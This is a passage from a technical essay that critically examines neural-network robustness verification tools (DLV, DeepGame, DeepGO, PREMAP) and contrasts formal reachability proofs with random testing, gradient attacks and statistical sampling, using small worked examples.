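Theorem 2 requires the manipulations to be minimal and the ladders to be complete and covering. Huang and colleagues consider minimal manipulations impractical to compute, so they rely instead on the discretisation argument, which justifies steps of one grey level in one pixel.

The settings of the MNIST experiments are much coarser than this. Huang and colleagues scaled the pixels to values between 0 and 1, so one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004. When they ran DLV in the input layer on the image of the 7, they let each pixel change by 1.0. With the step length they list for MNIST, a pixel goes from black to white in a single step, which skips the 254 levels in between.

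The steps are also coarse in the first hidden layer. The layer has 26 × 26 × 32 = 21,632 neurons, which fits 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, since a 3 × 3 block has 26 × 26 possible positions in a 28 × 28 image. Each neuron would then depend on nine pixels. If the absolute values of a neuron's nine weights add up to 2, changing its value before activation by 1 requires changing all nine pixels by half the range from black to white, or some of them by more. DLV never checks the many real pictures whose activations fall between two neighbouring points of its search.

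The search also omits most combinations of the changes it does consider. With the limit of 40 neurons and five neurons per feature, there are eight features with 242 manipulations each, or 1,936 in total. The full grid of three values for each of 40 neurons has 3⁴⁰ points, about 10¹⁹. Complete ladders would have to reach every grid point in the region, unless the features really were independent.

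DLV also manipulated only a small part of each starting layer, for instance 0.6 per cent of the second layer of VGG16 for the street sign that it reported safe. The refinement from layer to layer was only approximate, with a tolerance ε as large as the steps in the starting layer.

The formula that DLV reports, N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x, is therefore weaker than the word "safe" suggests, because it covers only the chosen manipulations Δₖ. Even this formula is too strong for these experiments, since it presupposes complete and covering ladders. The search shows only that the network gave the class of x to every image DLV tried, which is a result about finitely many images, as in testing. For the whole region, the right answer in all these cases would have been "unknown".

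The comparison table indicates how weak the evidence is. In it, Huang and colleagues counted an image as a failure when DLV reached its limit without finding a class change. In the MNIST experiment with 40 neurons, the same outcome in every layer counts as "safe". With up to 75 neurons, DLV found no class change for 47.7 per cent of the images, and with up to 450, for only 2 per cent. So the larger search found a class change for at least 96 per cent of the images that had withstood the smaller one. This doesn't contradict the formula, since a larger limit means a larger region. But anyone who had taken the result with 75 neurons as evidence that the network handles slightly altered digits correctly would have been wrong about almost all of those images.

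JSMA provides a similar check. At its better setting, it found misclassifications for 99 per cent of the images, while DLV with 150 neurons found none for 21 per cent. So for at least 20 per cent of the images, JSMA found a misclassified version and DLV did not. JSMA's pictures may lie outside the regions that DLV searched, so this result doesn't refute any formula, but it again shows how little those regions cover.

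### What a reported misclassification establishes

These weaknesses do not affect the misclassifications, because DLV maps each changed activation back to an image before determining its class. If the class differs from that of the original, the image demonstrates the change. Whether the steps were minimal, how few neurons DLV changed and how roughly it refined them affect only whether the search finds such an image.

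However, the picture is a counterexample to a particular claim only if it lies in that claim's input set X. When the search begins in a hidden layer, there may be no set X, and Huang and colleagues then propose to check only that some image with the changed activation has a different class. Refuting robustness within a distance ε requires measuring how far the picture is from the original. The stop sign that was classified as a speed limit, at an L¹ distance of 0.045, refutes a claim about all images within 0.05 but does not refute one about all images within 0.01.

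A person also has to decide whether the network made a mistake. DLV detects that the class changed. Counting this as a mistake assumes that a human would still give the altered picture its original label, which becomes doubtful with larger changes. If an altered 7 looks like a 9, the network is right to call it a 9. Huang and colleagues suggest showing the altered pictures to human testers or using them to train the network further. Both uses make sense even to someone who gives no weight to DLV's "safe" verdicts.

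The solver works with real numbers, but saving the altered image in an ordinary file rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels. If the image lies very close to the boundary between two classes, rounding might restore the original class, so the network should also be run on the saved file.

### A version of DLV that is sound

Liu and colleagues reimplemented DLV, along with 17 or so other methods, in a package meant for teaching. Their version keeps the search in hidden layers but gives up the theory of minimal manipulations. It works as follows:

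1. It computes a box for each layer by interval arithmetic. If the box for the output lies inside Y, it returns "holds" and stops.
2. Otherwise it chooses a sampling distance for the inputs and derives one for each hidden neuron. For neuron j in layer i, this is εᵢⱼ = γ · maxₘ σ(|wⱼₘ| εᵢ₋₁,ₘ), where wⱼₘ is the weight from neuron m in the previous layer and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes the samples finer.
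3. In each layer, it starts from the activation of the centre of X and moves one neuron at a time up and down through its box, leaving the others alone. For each sample it runs the remaining layers.
4. If a sample leads to an output outside Y, it solves an optimisation problem to find an input in X that produces the sample. If there is one, it returns "violated" with this counterexample.
5. If the whole search finds no counterexample, it still returns "violated", together with the computed output box.

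Step 1 makes the program sound, because the verdict "holds" is now based on a set that contains every reachable output. Step 5 makes the program incomplete, because it can report a violation when the property holds but the interval bounds are too loose to show it. Such a verdict comes without a counterexample, so the user can recognise it.

All three outcomes occur in the two-input example, for which interval arithmetic gives the output range [0, 4]. The program proves y ≤ 4 in step 1. For the false claim y ≤ 1.5, suppose the sampling distance is 0.5 for the inputs and γ = 0.5, so the distance is 0.25 for the hidden neurons. Starting from (0, 0), the search reaches the hidden activation (1.75, 0), whose output is 1.75. The input (0.875, 0.875) produces this activation, so the program returns a genuine counterexample. The claim y ≤ 3.5 is true, but the output box extends to 4. The search samples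 outputs between 3.5 and 4, and the program returns "violated" even though it finds that no input produces them.

When the search finds nothing, this version reports "unsafe" and the original reports "safe", but either verdict may be wrong.

The benchmarks by Liu and colleagues provide almost no evidence of how well DLV performs. Their version requires a network with a single output, so they left it out of the MNIST tests, and it is also absent from their ACAS Xu results. They ran it only on a toy network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, where all 16 methods they tried returned "holds". They list DLV's time as 0.0000 seconds. Their version can return "holds" only in step 1, which uses interval arithmetic, so the search through hidden layers never began.

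Testing the original again would mean setting up outdated software. The installation notes by Huang and colleagues require Theano, a discontinued library, as the Keras backend and version 2.4 of the image library OpenCV. The code page lists no packaged release.

### Objections and answers

The computer scientist Lindsey Kuper published the earliest detailed criticism on decomposition.al in November 2016, a few weeks after the first version of the DLV paper. She welcomed the work as a clear advance on that of Pulina and Tacchella and accepted that DLV would find any adversarial input in the region it searched, but her objections concerned the property being verified.

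Her main one was that DLV answers questions about a single image only. It cannot verify that a classifier is robust on every image to all perturbations below a given size. Huang and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately, stating in the 2017 version that they are interested in the safety of an individual decision. The restriction also makes sense because any classifier that uses at least two classes on a connected set of inputs has a boundary between them, and tiny perturbations change the class of inputs right next to that boundary. In the one-input example, x = 0.449 is in class A and x = 0.45 is in class B. A claim of robustness for every possible input is therefore false for every useful classifier. A general claim would have to exclude inputs near boundaries, and somebody would have to specify which ones.

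Kuper also asked what Assumption 1 means in deeper layers, where human judgement is of little help. The 2017 version still makes this assumption, and computing the hidden regions automatically does not explain what a human is supposed to believe about an activation.

Her remaining concern was that the permitted manipulations could produce "adversarial" pictures whose changes are obvious to a person, and she pointed to one of the paper's figures as an example. Huang and colleagues concede this for CIFAR-10 but reply, in effect, that the network still misclassifies the pictures. That is a fair answer if a person would still give the altered picture its original label. But visible changes weaken the comparison with adversarial examples that nobody can tell from the original.

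Katz and colleagues challenged the guarantee itself, objecting that DLV's finite sets of points may not represent the infinite sets they come from. In their 2017 paper, Huang and colleagues write that the benefits of handling continuous spaces directly, as Reluplex does, are not yet clear, because earlier work had argued that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples.

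They don't spell the argument out, but one version of it would help DLV. If the network's scores were exactly linear in the activations, each class would occupy a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A box whose corners all belong to one class would then lie entirely in that class, so checking the corners would be enough. Within a feature, DLV checks every combination of steps, which includes all the corners. The closer a network is to linear over the length of one step, the more plausible it is that the points between those DLV checks belong to the same class.

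Networks are only piecewise linear, and Huang and colleagues give no bound on how far theirs deviate from linearity over a step of 1. Their own two-dimensional example shows that the deviation can matter, because checking all nine grid points at the corners of the four unit squares around x misses the class change. Linear behaviour explains why a coarse search finds so many misclassifications, but it cannot support a proof that there are none without a measure of how linear the network is.

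The disagreement about scale follows from the one about guarantees. In 2017, DLV was applied to a much larger network than Reluplex was. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, while an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Yet *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) describes state-of-the-art formal verification as limited to small systems. That assessment makes sense if "verification" requires a guarantee for every input in a set, which Reluplex gave for its small networks and DLV did not give for VGG16. It is hard to reconcile with counting DLV's verdict on a street sign as a verification of VGG16.

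In their conclusion, Huang and colleagues call the results encouraging because DLV sometimes finds adversarial examples in seconds when it changes few neurons. But they write that verification is exponential in the number of features and has "prohibitive complexity for larger images". They suggest running the search in parallel, and ask whether regularities in the network's behaviour would permit a symbolic approach, which would reason about whole sets of points at once.

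## After DLV: games and Lipschitz bounds

DLV's "safe" verdicts depend on an assumption that nobody could check: that no new class appears between neighbouring points of the search. In their next papers, Huang and Kwiatkowska replaced this minimality assumption with a number. A Lipschitz constant K bounds how fast a network's output can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

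If we know a Lipschitz constant K for the network, one run at input x bounds the output at every other input, and the bound is tighter closer to x. A finite number of runs therefore bounds the output everywhere.

The graph of the one-input example has slopes of 0, 1 and −1, so K = 1. A ladder with steps of 0.2 missed class B, the interval [0.45, 0.55], because the output is zero at all six of the ladder's points. With K = 1, the output halfway between two of these points could be as high as 0.1, and class B starts at an output of 0.05. A verifier that uses K can therefore detect that the ladder's steps are too large, which DLV could not do.

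Most networks have such a constant. Earlier work had shown this for ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska added sigmoid, tanh and softmax layers in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018). Softmax layers turn scores into confidences that sum to 1.

### How far one evaluation reaches

In a classifier, the class changes when a rival's score overtakes the score of the current class c. Let g(x) be the margin at x, meaning the lead of class c over its closest rival, and let ħⱼ be the Lipschitz constant of the score for class j. Moving a distance r away from x lowers the score of c by at most ħ_c·r and raises the score of a rival j by at most ħⱼ·r. No input closer to x than

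r(x) = g(x) / maxⱼ (ħ_c + ħⱼ)

can therefore have a different class. This ball does the job of DLV's minimal step, but a program can compute its size.

The maximum safe radius of x is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different class. In the one-input example, let class A always score 0.05 and class B score f(x). At x = 0 the margin is 0.05 and the two Lipschitz constants are 0 and 1, so r(0) = 0.05, while the true maximum safe radius is 0.45.

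To get closer to the true value, Wu and colleagues lay a grid with spacing τ over the region around x and look for the nearest grid point with a different class, at distance D from x. That grid point is an adversarial example, so the maximum safe radius is at most D. Let h be half the diagonal of a grid cell, so that every input in the region lies within h of a grid point. If r is at least h at every grid point, the maximum safe radius is also at least D − h. To see why, suppose there were an adversarial example less than D − h from x. Its nearest grid point would have the same class as the example and would lie less than D from x, but no grid point that close has a different class from x.

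With τ = 0.1 in the one-input example, the nearest grid point in class B is 0.5, so D = 0.5 and h = 0.05. The theorem gives a range from 0.45 to 0.5, and the true value is at the lower end.

However, the condition can fail on a finer grid. With τ = 0.04, the grid point 0.44 is in class A with a margin of only 0.01, less than h = 0.02. The first grid point in class B is 0.48, so the theorem's formula would give a range from 0.46 to 0.48, which excludes the true value. In a region with hundreds of dimensions, a class boundary will almost inevitably pass close to some grid point. The theorem is therefore most useful in regions without a boundary, where meeting the condition at every grid point proves that the whole region is safe.

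In an earlier version of the condition, Wicker and colleagues required τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ, where ℓ is the smallest change in confidence between any two inputs with different classes. For a continuous classifier ℓ is zero, because two inputs on either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close, so no grid is fine enough. They suggested estimating ℓ from the training and test images, which gives a usable number but no proof. Wu and colleagues instead use the margin at each grid point, which at least makes the condition checkable.

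### Search as a game between two players

Images have too many grid points to check them all, so both papers organise the search as a turn-based game. Player I picks a feature of the image, a group of pixels that seem to belong together. Player II then picks pixels within that feature and brightens or darkens them by τ. The game ends when the class changes or the image leaves the region.

For the maximum safe radius, the two players cooperate to find an adversarial example as close to the original as possible. The game is therefore a single search that makes its decisions in two stages. Choosing the feature first directs the search towards pixels that are likely to matter.

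Wicker and colleagues find the features with SIFT, an older computer-vision algorithm that locates distinctive spots in a picture without using the network. Their search needs only the network's outputs, whereas DLV uses the weights. Wu and colleagues also offer a partition that ranks pixels by how strongly they affect the classification.

The players can also compete, with Player I picking features to make an adversarial example hard to reach. The outcome then measures how robust the most robust feature is. Wu and colleagues divided a photograph of a ship into ten features and, after three rounds of search, found that a Euclidean distance of 1.75 was enough to change the class whichever feature Player I chose. They computed lower bounds for this game using alpha-beta pruning, a method from chess programs that skips moves that cannot affect the result.

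### Upper bounds from tree search, lower bounds from A*

Every adversarial example gives an upper bound on the maximum safe radius. Wu and colleagues look for close ones with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up part of the game tree by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the original image, it descends through the existing tree. At each node it chooses a branch at random, favouring branches that have led to short distances and branches that it has rarely visited.
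2. At a leaf, it adds the possible next moves to the tree.
3. From each new node it plays random moves until the game ends.
4. It passes the final distance back up to all the nodes on the path, and keeps the closest adversarial example so far.

The user can stop the search at any time and keep the best upper bound found so far. The search is guaranteed to find the closest adversarial example on the grid only once the tree is complete, and Wu and colleagues estimate that the tree has roughly 1000²⁰ nodes for small images and 50000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet photographs.

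Lower bounds require a search that leaves nothing out. A* is a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. It always continues from the node with the smallest sum of the distance so far and the estimated distance still to go. If the estimate is never too high, A* cannot miss a shorter path. Wu and colleagues use r(x) as the estimate, since no class change can occur within that distance of x. When A* has explored all images up to a given distance without finding a class change, that distance becomes the new lower bound.

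This bound applies to images on the grid. Extending it to all images requires subtracting h, which is 14τ in Euclidean distance for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels. Changing one pixel by one step moves the image by only τ, so A* has to search deep into the tree before the bound exceeds h.

For one handwritten 4, Wu and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 2.84 and a lower bound of 0.012. A distance of 2.84 corresponds to turning about eight pixels from black to white, and 0.012 to changing one pixel by about three grey levels. The upper bound is more than 200 times the lower one. Each round of tree search typically took minutes, while rounds of A* took minutes at first but could take hours later. When Wu and colleagues fixed the number of rounds and let the search change more features, from two up to all ten, the gap between the bounds widened.

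The method's practical success is in its upper bounds. On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, Wu and colleagues' tool, DeepGame, changed the class by altering 6.1 pixels on average and took about 4 seconds per image. DLV needed 13.0 pixels and 181 seconds, and JSMA needed 33.9 pixels and 3 seconds. For this test DeepGame inflated the A* estimate to find adversarial examples faster, which gives up the lower bound. DLV did better than JSMA here but worse in the DLV paper, which measured the size of the changes instead of the number of pixels. Such rankings also depend on settings. Wicker and colleagues reported an average of 14.1 pixels for their tool on MNIST, while Wu and colleagues measured 28.0 for the same tool.

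Wicker and colleagues also attacked the network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. Each image has 37,632 input values, and changing about five of them was enough on average to change the classification, at 0.3 seconds per image. They took the 500 images that the network had not classified as green and made it classify all of them as green, a result that doesn't depend on any safety guarantee.

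### DeepGO: computing an output range

The games are used to find the distance to the nearest class change, while Ruan and colleagues returned to computing the reachable set. Their tool, DeepGO, computes the range of a number w(x) that depends on the network's output, such as its confidence in one class. A continuous function on a box takes every value between its minimum and maximum, so these two numbers determine the reachable set of w. If w is the largest lead of any other class over the original input's class, the network is safe on the box when the maximum of w is below zero.

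Consider the maximum for one input x between a and b. DeepGO first runs the network at a and b. From each evaluated point, the output can rise with a slope of at most K, so the graph of w must stay below two lines that start at the evaluated points and meet at a peak. The height of this peak is an upper bound on w. DeepGO then evaluates w at the peak's position y, which replaces the peak with two lower ones, and continues with whichever peak is now the highest. If the old peak had height p, both new peaks have height

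(p + w(y)) / 2.

In the one-input example, with K = 1, the evaluations at 0 and 1 both give 0, and the lines meet at x = 0.5 at a height of 0.5. The output there is 0.1, so the two new peaks have height 0.3. They are at x = 0.3 and x = 0.7, and the search continues there:

| Inputs evaluated | Largest output so far | Upper bound on the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| also 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
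| also 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| also 0.15, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Five runs of the network prove that the output never exceeds 0.15. After nine runs the two columns are equal, so the exact maximum is 0.1. Usually the columns get closer without becoming equal, and DeepGO stops when they differ by at most a tolerance ε. It finds the minimum the same way, with the roles of the upper and lower bounds swapped.

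Ruan and colleagues prove that the gap always closes, but one step of their proof is incomplete. It infers that the bounds converge to the true value because they keep improving and never pass it, but such bounds can still level off before reaching it. The formula for the new peaks supplies the missing step. As long as the gap exceeds ε, the highest peak is more than ε above every output found so far, so each new peak is more than ε/2 lower than the old one, and each new evaluation point is more than ε/K from its neighbours. The interval has room for only about K(b − a)/ε such points, so the search has to end.

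### Several inputs

For more than one input, DeepGO nests these searches. The maximum over x₁ and x₂ equals the maximum over x₁ of the largest output that any x₂ gives for that x₁, so each evaluation in the outer search over x₁ requires a full inner search over x₂. The errors from each level add up, so the total error grows only linearly with the number of inputs.

In the two-input example, the largest output over x₂ for a fixed x₁ is x₁ + 1. The outer search evaluates this at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1 and gets 0 and 2. The output changes by at most 2 per unit of x₁, so lines of slope 2 drawn inward and upward from these two points bound it from above. They meet at x₁ = 0.5 at a height of 3, which is the first upper bound. The value there is 1.5, which lowers the bound to 2.25. If each inner search has an error of up to 0.1, the bound becomes 2.35. This proves y ≤ 2.5 but takes 39 runs of a network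 with only two ReLUs.

Each additional input multiplies the number of runs. If K = 1 and ε = 0.05, one pixel with values between 0 and 1 may need about 20 runs. Eight pixels may need 20⁸, about 26 billion, and the 196 pixels of a small 14 × 14 image may need about 10²⁵⁵. These are worst cases, and the adaptive search often does better, but the number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Wu and colleagues prove that the games also take time exponential in the number of inputs, though polynomial in the number of steps across the region.

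Ruan and colleagues present the complexity as an advantage. They call their problem NP-complete in the number of inputs that may change, while the complexity of other verifiers grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons, which is usually much larger. Their hardness proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network, but they wrongly claim that the formula has a solution exactly when w cannot reach zero. In fact w can always reach zero, because some input always makes a clause false. The construction does show that w falls to −1 or lower for some input if the formula has a solution and is zero everywhere if it has none, which is enough to prove hardness. Their argument that the problem lies in NP is weaker, because it optimises one input at a time and may miss an optimum that requires changing several together.

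The size of the network still has some effect, because a larger network takes longer to run and may have a larger Lipschitz constant.

### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

A simple way to bound K is to multiply the norms of the weight matrices, each of which measures how much a layer can stretch a vector. In the one-input example the norms are √3 and √6, which gives K ≤ 4.24 instead of 1. This bound is valid, but using it, the same method proves only that the output stays below 0.56 after five runs, compared with 0.15 when K = 1. In the worst case, a constant 4.24 times too large requires 4.24 times as many runs for a network with one input, and more than 100,000 times as many for a network with eight. The excess usually compounds from layer to layer, because multiplying the norms assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can, and in the direction that the next layer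 stretches most.

Even the best Lipschitz constant is set by the steepest part of the graph. The one-input example is flat over 80 per cent of its range, but because of the small bump, the search must assume that the function could rise with slope 1 anywhere.

DeepGO can therefore estimate K during the search. It takes the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points and multiplies it by a factor η greater than 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this preserves convergence because the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant. That would be true if the evaluated points filled the interval, but the search stops long before then. In the one-input example, the outputs at 0 and 1 are both zero, so the estimated slope is zero even after it is multiplied by η. The upper bound is then zero too, which closes the gap, and the search would stop with a maximum of 0 when the true maximum is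 0.1. DLV failed in the same way with steps of 0.2, because it also relied on the points it had checked to draw a conclusion about those it hadn't.

In the notes to their code, Ruan and colleagues state that they set K before the search in their first experiment and estimated it during the search in the second. Only the first experiment therefore has the full guarantee, and only if K was set large enough. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) still uses the same nested search with the same kind of estimate.

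### What DeepGO achieved

The first experiment compared DeepGO with Reluplex and with SHERLOCK, a tool that computes output ranges by combining local search with mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers). The six networks had two inputs, each between 0 and 10, and the tolerance was 0.01. Ruan and colleagues took the times for the other tools from the SHERLOCK paper, whose authors had used a more powerful computer. Three of the six networks show the pattern:

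| Network | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 100 neurons | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 hidden layers, 250 neurons | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO averaged about 5 seconds over all six, 36 times faster than SHERLOCK. This setting favours DeepGO most, because two inputs keep the nesting shallow while the number of neurons slows the other tools down.

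For the second experiment, Ruan and colleagues trained seven networks with 5 to 19 layers on handwritten digits reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. They chose 20 images and four groups of eight pixels. In each test, the pixels of one group could take any values between black and white, while the other 188 stayed fixed. For one image of a 0, the network's original confidence was 99.95 per cent, and DeepGO found that it could range from 74.36 to 99.98 per cent. Since the confidences sum to 1, no other digit can exceed 25.64 per cent, so the class cannot change. For an image of a 9, one network's confidence stayed above 94 per cent whatever values the eight pixels took, while another's fell to 1.8 per cent and the network classified the digit as an 8. None of the seven networks was safe in all cases.

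These ranges are more informative than a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict, although they depend on the estimated K. Ruan and colleagues also claim that DeepGO can handle networks with millions of neurons, which may be true when few inputs vary. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, which Huang and Ruan co-wrote, says that the method works with state-of-the-art networks but is limited by the number of inputs that change.

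The survey also describes DeepTRE, a related tool that uses Hamming distance, the number of changed inputs. DeepTRE bounds the average maximum safe radius over a test set, so its result applies to the network rather than to a single image.

### From outputs back to inputs

Kwiatkowska's later work with other colleagues works backwards from outputs to inputs. The preimage of an output set O is the set of all inputs in X that the network maps into O. For a controller that steers a car, the preimage of "turn left" contains all the situations in which the car turns left. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes both an over-approximation of this set and an under-approximation, which contains only inputs that lead to O. It extends *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), which concentrated on the under-approximation.

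The method now computes linear relaxations from the network's weights, as α-CROWN does, instead of using a Lipschitz constant K. If O is the set of outputs with y ≥ 1, and the network's output is at least some linear function L(x), then every input with L(x) ≥ 1 leads to O. A linear upper bound similarly gives an over-approximation of the inputs that lead to O. Unlike a single K, these bounds adapt to each part of the input set. On the flat stretch from 0 to 0.4 in the one-input example, where every ReLU is inactive, they give exactly zero without any search.

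In the two-input example, the lower bound y ≥ 2x₁ from the section on reachable sets shows that all inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.5 are in the preimage of y ≥ 1. These inputs cover 25 per cent of the input square, and the true preimage covers 31.25 per cent. PREMAP splits the square along the line where a ReLU switches on, here x₁ = x₂, and computes new bounds on each side. Where x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU is inactive and y ≥ x₁ + x₂, so inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 are also in the preimage. This raises the proven share of the square to 28.1 per cent. Splitting on the other ReLU as well gives the exact preimage.

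An ordinary verifier adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to improve the worst case, because one bad input is enough to make the property fail. PREMAP, by Zhang and colleagues, instead adjusts them to make the under-approximation as large as possible, or the over-approximation as small as possible. It estimates the volumes of these approximations from random samples, and also uses the estimates to decide which part to split next. A poor estimate can slow PREMAP down, but it cannot put a wrong input into the under-approximation, because the linear bounds alone determine which inputs it contains.

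The result can establish that at least a proportion p of the inputs in X lead to acceptable outputs, which DLV and DeepGO could not do. With p = 1 this is nearly ordinary verification, except that it ignores exceptions with no volume, such as single points. A guarantee with a smaller p is still useful for a network that fails the ordinary test. In the example, y ≥ 1 for at least a quarter of the inputs, and the first linear bound already proves this. However, the verdict is a proof only if the program computes the volume of the final under-approximation exactly or bounds it from below. Zhang and colleagues note that exact volumes take a lot of computation, but estimating the volume by sampling would reintroduce statistical error at the last step.

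One test of PREMAP used a small network that assigns a car's position to one of four parking lots, with two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs. An exact method took over 3,100 seconds to compute the preimage for each lot. PREMAP's under-approximations took 1.0 to 1.3 seconds and covered 92 to 96 per cent of the exact preimage. Its over-approximations were 6 to 10 per cent too large. Invprop, a competing tool, was slightly better at over-approximations but slower and less precise at under-approximations.

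The amount of computation can still grow exponentially. Cutting a box in half along each of d inputs produces 2ᵈ parts, so Zhang and colleagues recommend splitting the inputs only when there are few of them. For images they split on ReLUs instead, but the number of parts can then grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, as it does for other verifiers that use the network's weights.

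## How testing by samples differs from computing a reachable set

PREMAP uses random samples only to decide where to split, so an unlucky sample wastes time but can't make a proof wrong. Most people, however, sample a network's inputs to draw conclusions about its behaviour. In random testing, engineers run the network on random inputs to see whether any output is unsafe. An attack uses each result to steer the next run towards a misclassification. A statistical test infers from random samples how common unsafe outputs are. None of these methods can prove that no input in X leads to an unsafe output, as an over-approximation inside Y does.

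### A subset and a superset

Running the network on N inputs from X produces a finite set S of outputs. Every output in S belongs to the reachable set R, and R lies inside any over-approximation O, so

S ⊆ R ⊆ O.

If any output in the sampled set S falls outside the safe set Y, the safety claim is false. If O, an over-approximation of the reachable set, lies inside Y, the claim is true. If S lies inside Y but O does not, the claim could be true or false.

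In the two-input example, one run at (1, 0) refuted y ≤ 1.5, and the triangle bound proved y ≤ 3.5. Neither result settles whether y ≤ 2.5. That claim is true, so testing cannot refute it, and proving it requires a tighter enclosure.

The same holds for classifiers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states local robustness as a minimisation problem:

minimum over all x in X and all rival classes j of (yᵢ* − yⱼ).

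The network is robust if this smallest margin is above zero. Each sample gives an upper bound on it, and each relaxation gives a lower bound.

### Random testing

In the one-input example, the output is at least 0.05 (class B) only for inputs in [0.45, 0.55], a tenth of the inputs. The probability that N independent uniform samples all miss this interval is 0.9ᴺ, which is 0.97 per cent for N = 44. So 44 random samples would very probably find class B, which the ladder with steps of 0.2 missed.

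Sampling takes far longer when the network has more inputs. Since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), a few more ReLUs can compute the smallest of ten bumps f(x₁), …, f(x₁₀). Let class B be the input points for which this smallest value is at least 0.05. All ten inputs must then lie between 0.45 and 0.55, which is true of only 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ of the input set. About 46 billion samples are needed for a 99 per cent chance of hitting class B, which takes 13 hours at a million runs per second. With twenty inputs, it would take about 15 million years.

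The set of unsafe inputs can also have zero volume. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of the formulas have a solution. An input counts as a counterexample only if all its values are zeros and ones, so the counterexamples are isolated corners of the input box, which uniform random samples hit with probability zero.

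### Guided search: FGSM and PGD

An attacker who can read the weights doesn't have to guess. Let J(x) be the loss at input x, a number that grows as the network's score for the right class falls behind the others. The gradient ∇J(x) lists how fast J changes with each input value. FGSM, the fast one-step attack that Huang and colleagues compared with DLV, computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x)).

The formula comes from treating J as linear near x, so that a change η raises J by η · ∇J(x). If every input value may change by at most ε, moving each one by the full ε in the direction that increases J raises J the most. The total rise is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so hundreds of tiny changes can add up to a large effect.

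Networks are not linear over long distances, so PGD (projected gradient descent) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient again after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ))).

Here α is the step length, and Π moves a point that has left X back to the nearest point in X. If X is a box, Π sets any value outside its limits to the nearest limit. PGD usually starts from a random point in X and restarts many times. Madry and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for training robust networks (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025, *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*).

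An attack on the claim y ≤ 1.5 in the two-input example can use y as J. At (0.5, 0) both ReLUs are active and the gradient is (2, 0). With ε = 0.5, FGSM moves to (1, 0), where the output is 2, so one step refutes the claim. At (−0.5, 0) both ReLUs are inactive and the gradient is zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves. The same is true of every starting point in a quarter of the input square. From any other starting point, PGD with small steps reaches an output of 2.

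The graph of the one-input example is flat over 80 per cent of the input range. PGD finds class B if it starts on the slope between 0.4 and 0.6, so each start has a 20 per cent chance of success, twice that of a single random sample. With ten inputs, the chance falls to 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. That is a thousand times the chance for a random sample, but PGD would still need 45 million restarts for a 99 per cent chance of success.

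These networks are unusually hard to attack. Ordinary image classifiers have a useful gradient almost everywhere, and in the comparison with DLV even FGSM changed the class of 97 per cent of the digits at its largest setting. But a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the gradient may have been uninformative, as it is in these networks. Many defences train a network on adversarial examples until the attacks fail. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, often succeed against them.

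### What safe samples prove about a distribution

Random samples can prove something if the claim is about how often unsafe outputs occur. Suppose inputs arrive according to a probability distribution D, and let p be the probability that an input from D leads to an unsafe output. If p is at least q, then N independent samples from D are all safe with probability at most (1 − q)ᴺ. This is no more than δ when

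N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − q).

For q = δ = 0.001, the right-hand side is 6.9078 / 0.0010005 ≈ 6,904.3. If 6,905 samples are all safe, we have 99.9 per cent confidence that less than 0.1 per cent of the input distribution is unsafe. This confidence describes the test procedure, in which all 6,905 samples would be safe at most once in a thousand repetitions if the unsafe share were 0.1 per cent or more.

For small q, N is roughly ln(1/δ)/q, so showing that the failure rate is below a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many samples. The earlier certification work on the aircraft system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. At the same confidence, that many independent encounters without a fault would show a failure rate below about 4.6 per million.

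The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or neurons, so the 6,905 runs that are enough for the one-input example are also enough for a network of any size. The computation an exact verifier needs, however, can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

But the claim doesn't protect against an adversary. In the ten-input network, 6,905 uniform samples will almost certainly all be in class A. The resulting claim, that less than 0.1 per cent of the inputs are in class B, is true, and the actual share is far smaller. Yet the input with all ten values at 0.5 is in class B. An adversary needs only one such input, and one who can read the weights can work it out instead of drawing inputs from D.

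The statistical claim can also fail without an adversary. It applies only to the distribution the samples came from, so if the inputs the network receives in use cluster around 0.5, the share that is unsafe may be close to 100 per cent. The calculation also requires fresh samples, so it no longer applies if engineers retrain the network until it passes a fixed set of 6,905 tests.

### Randomized smoothing

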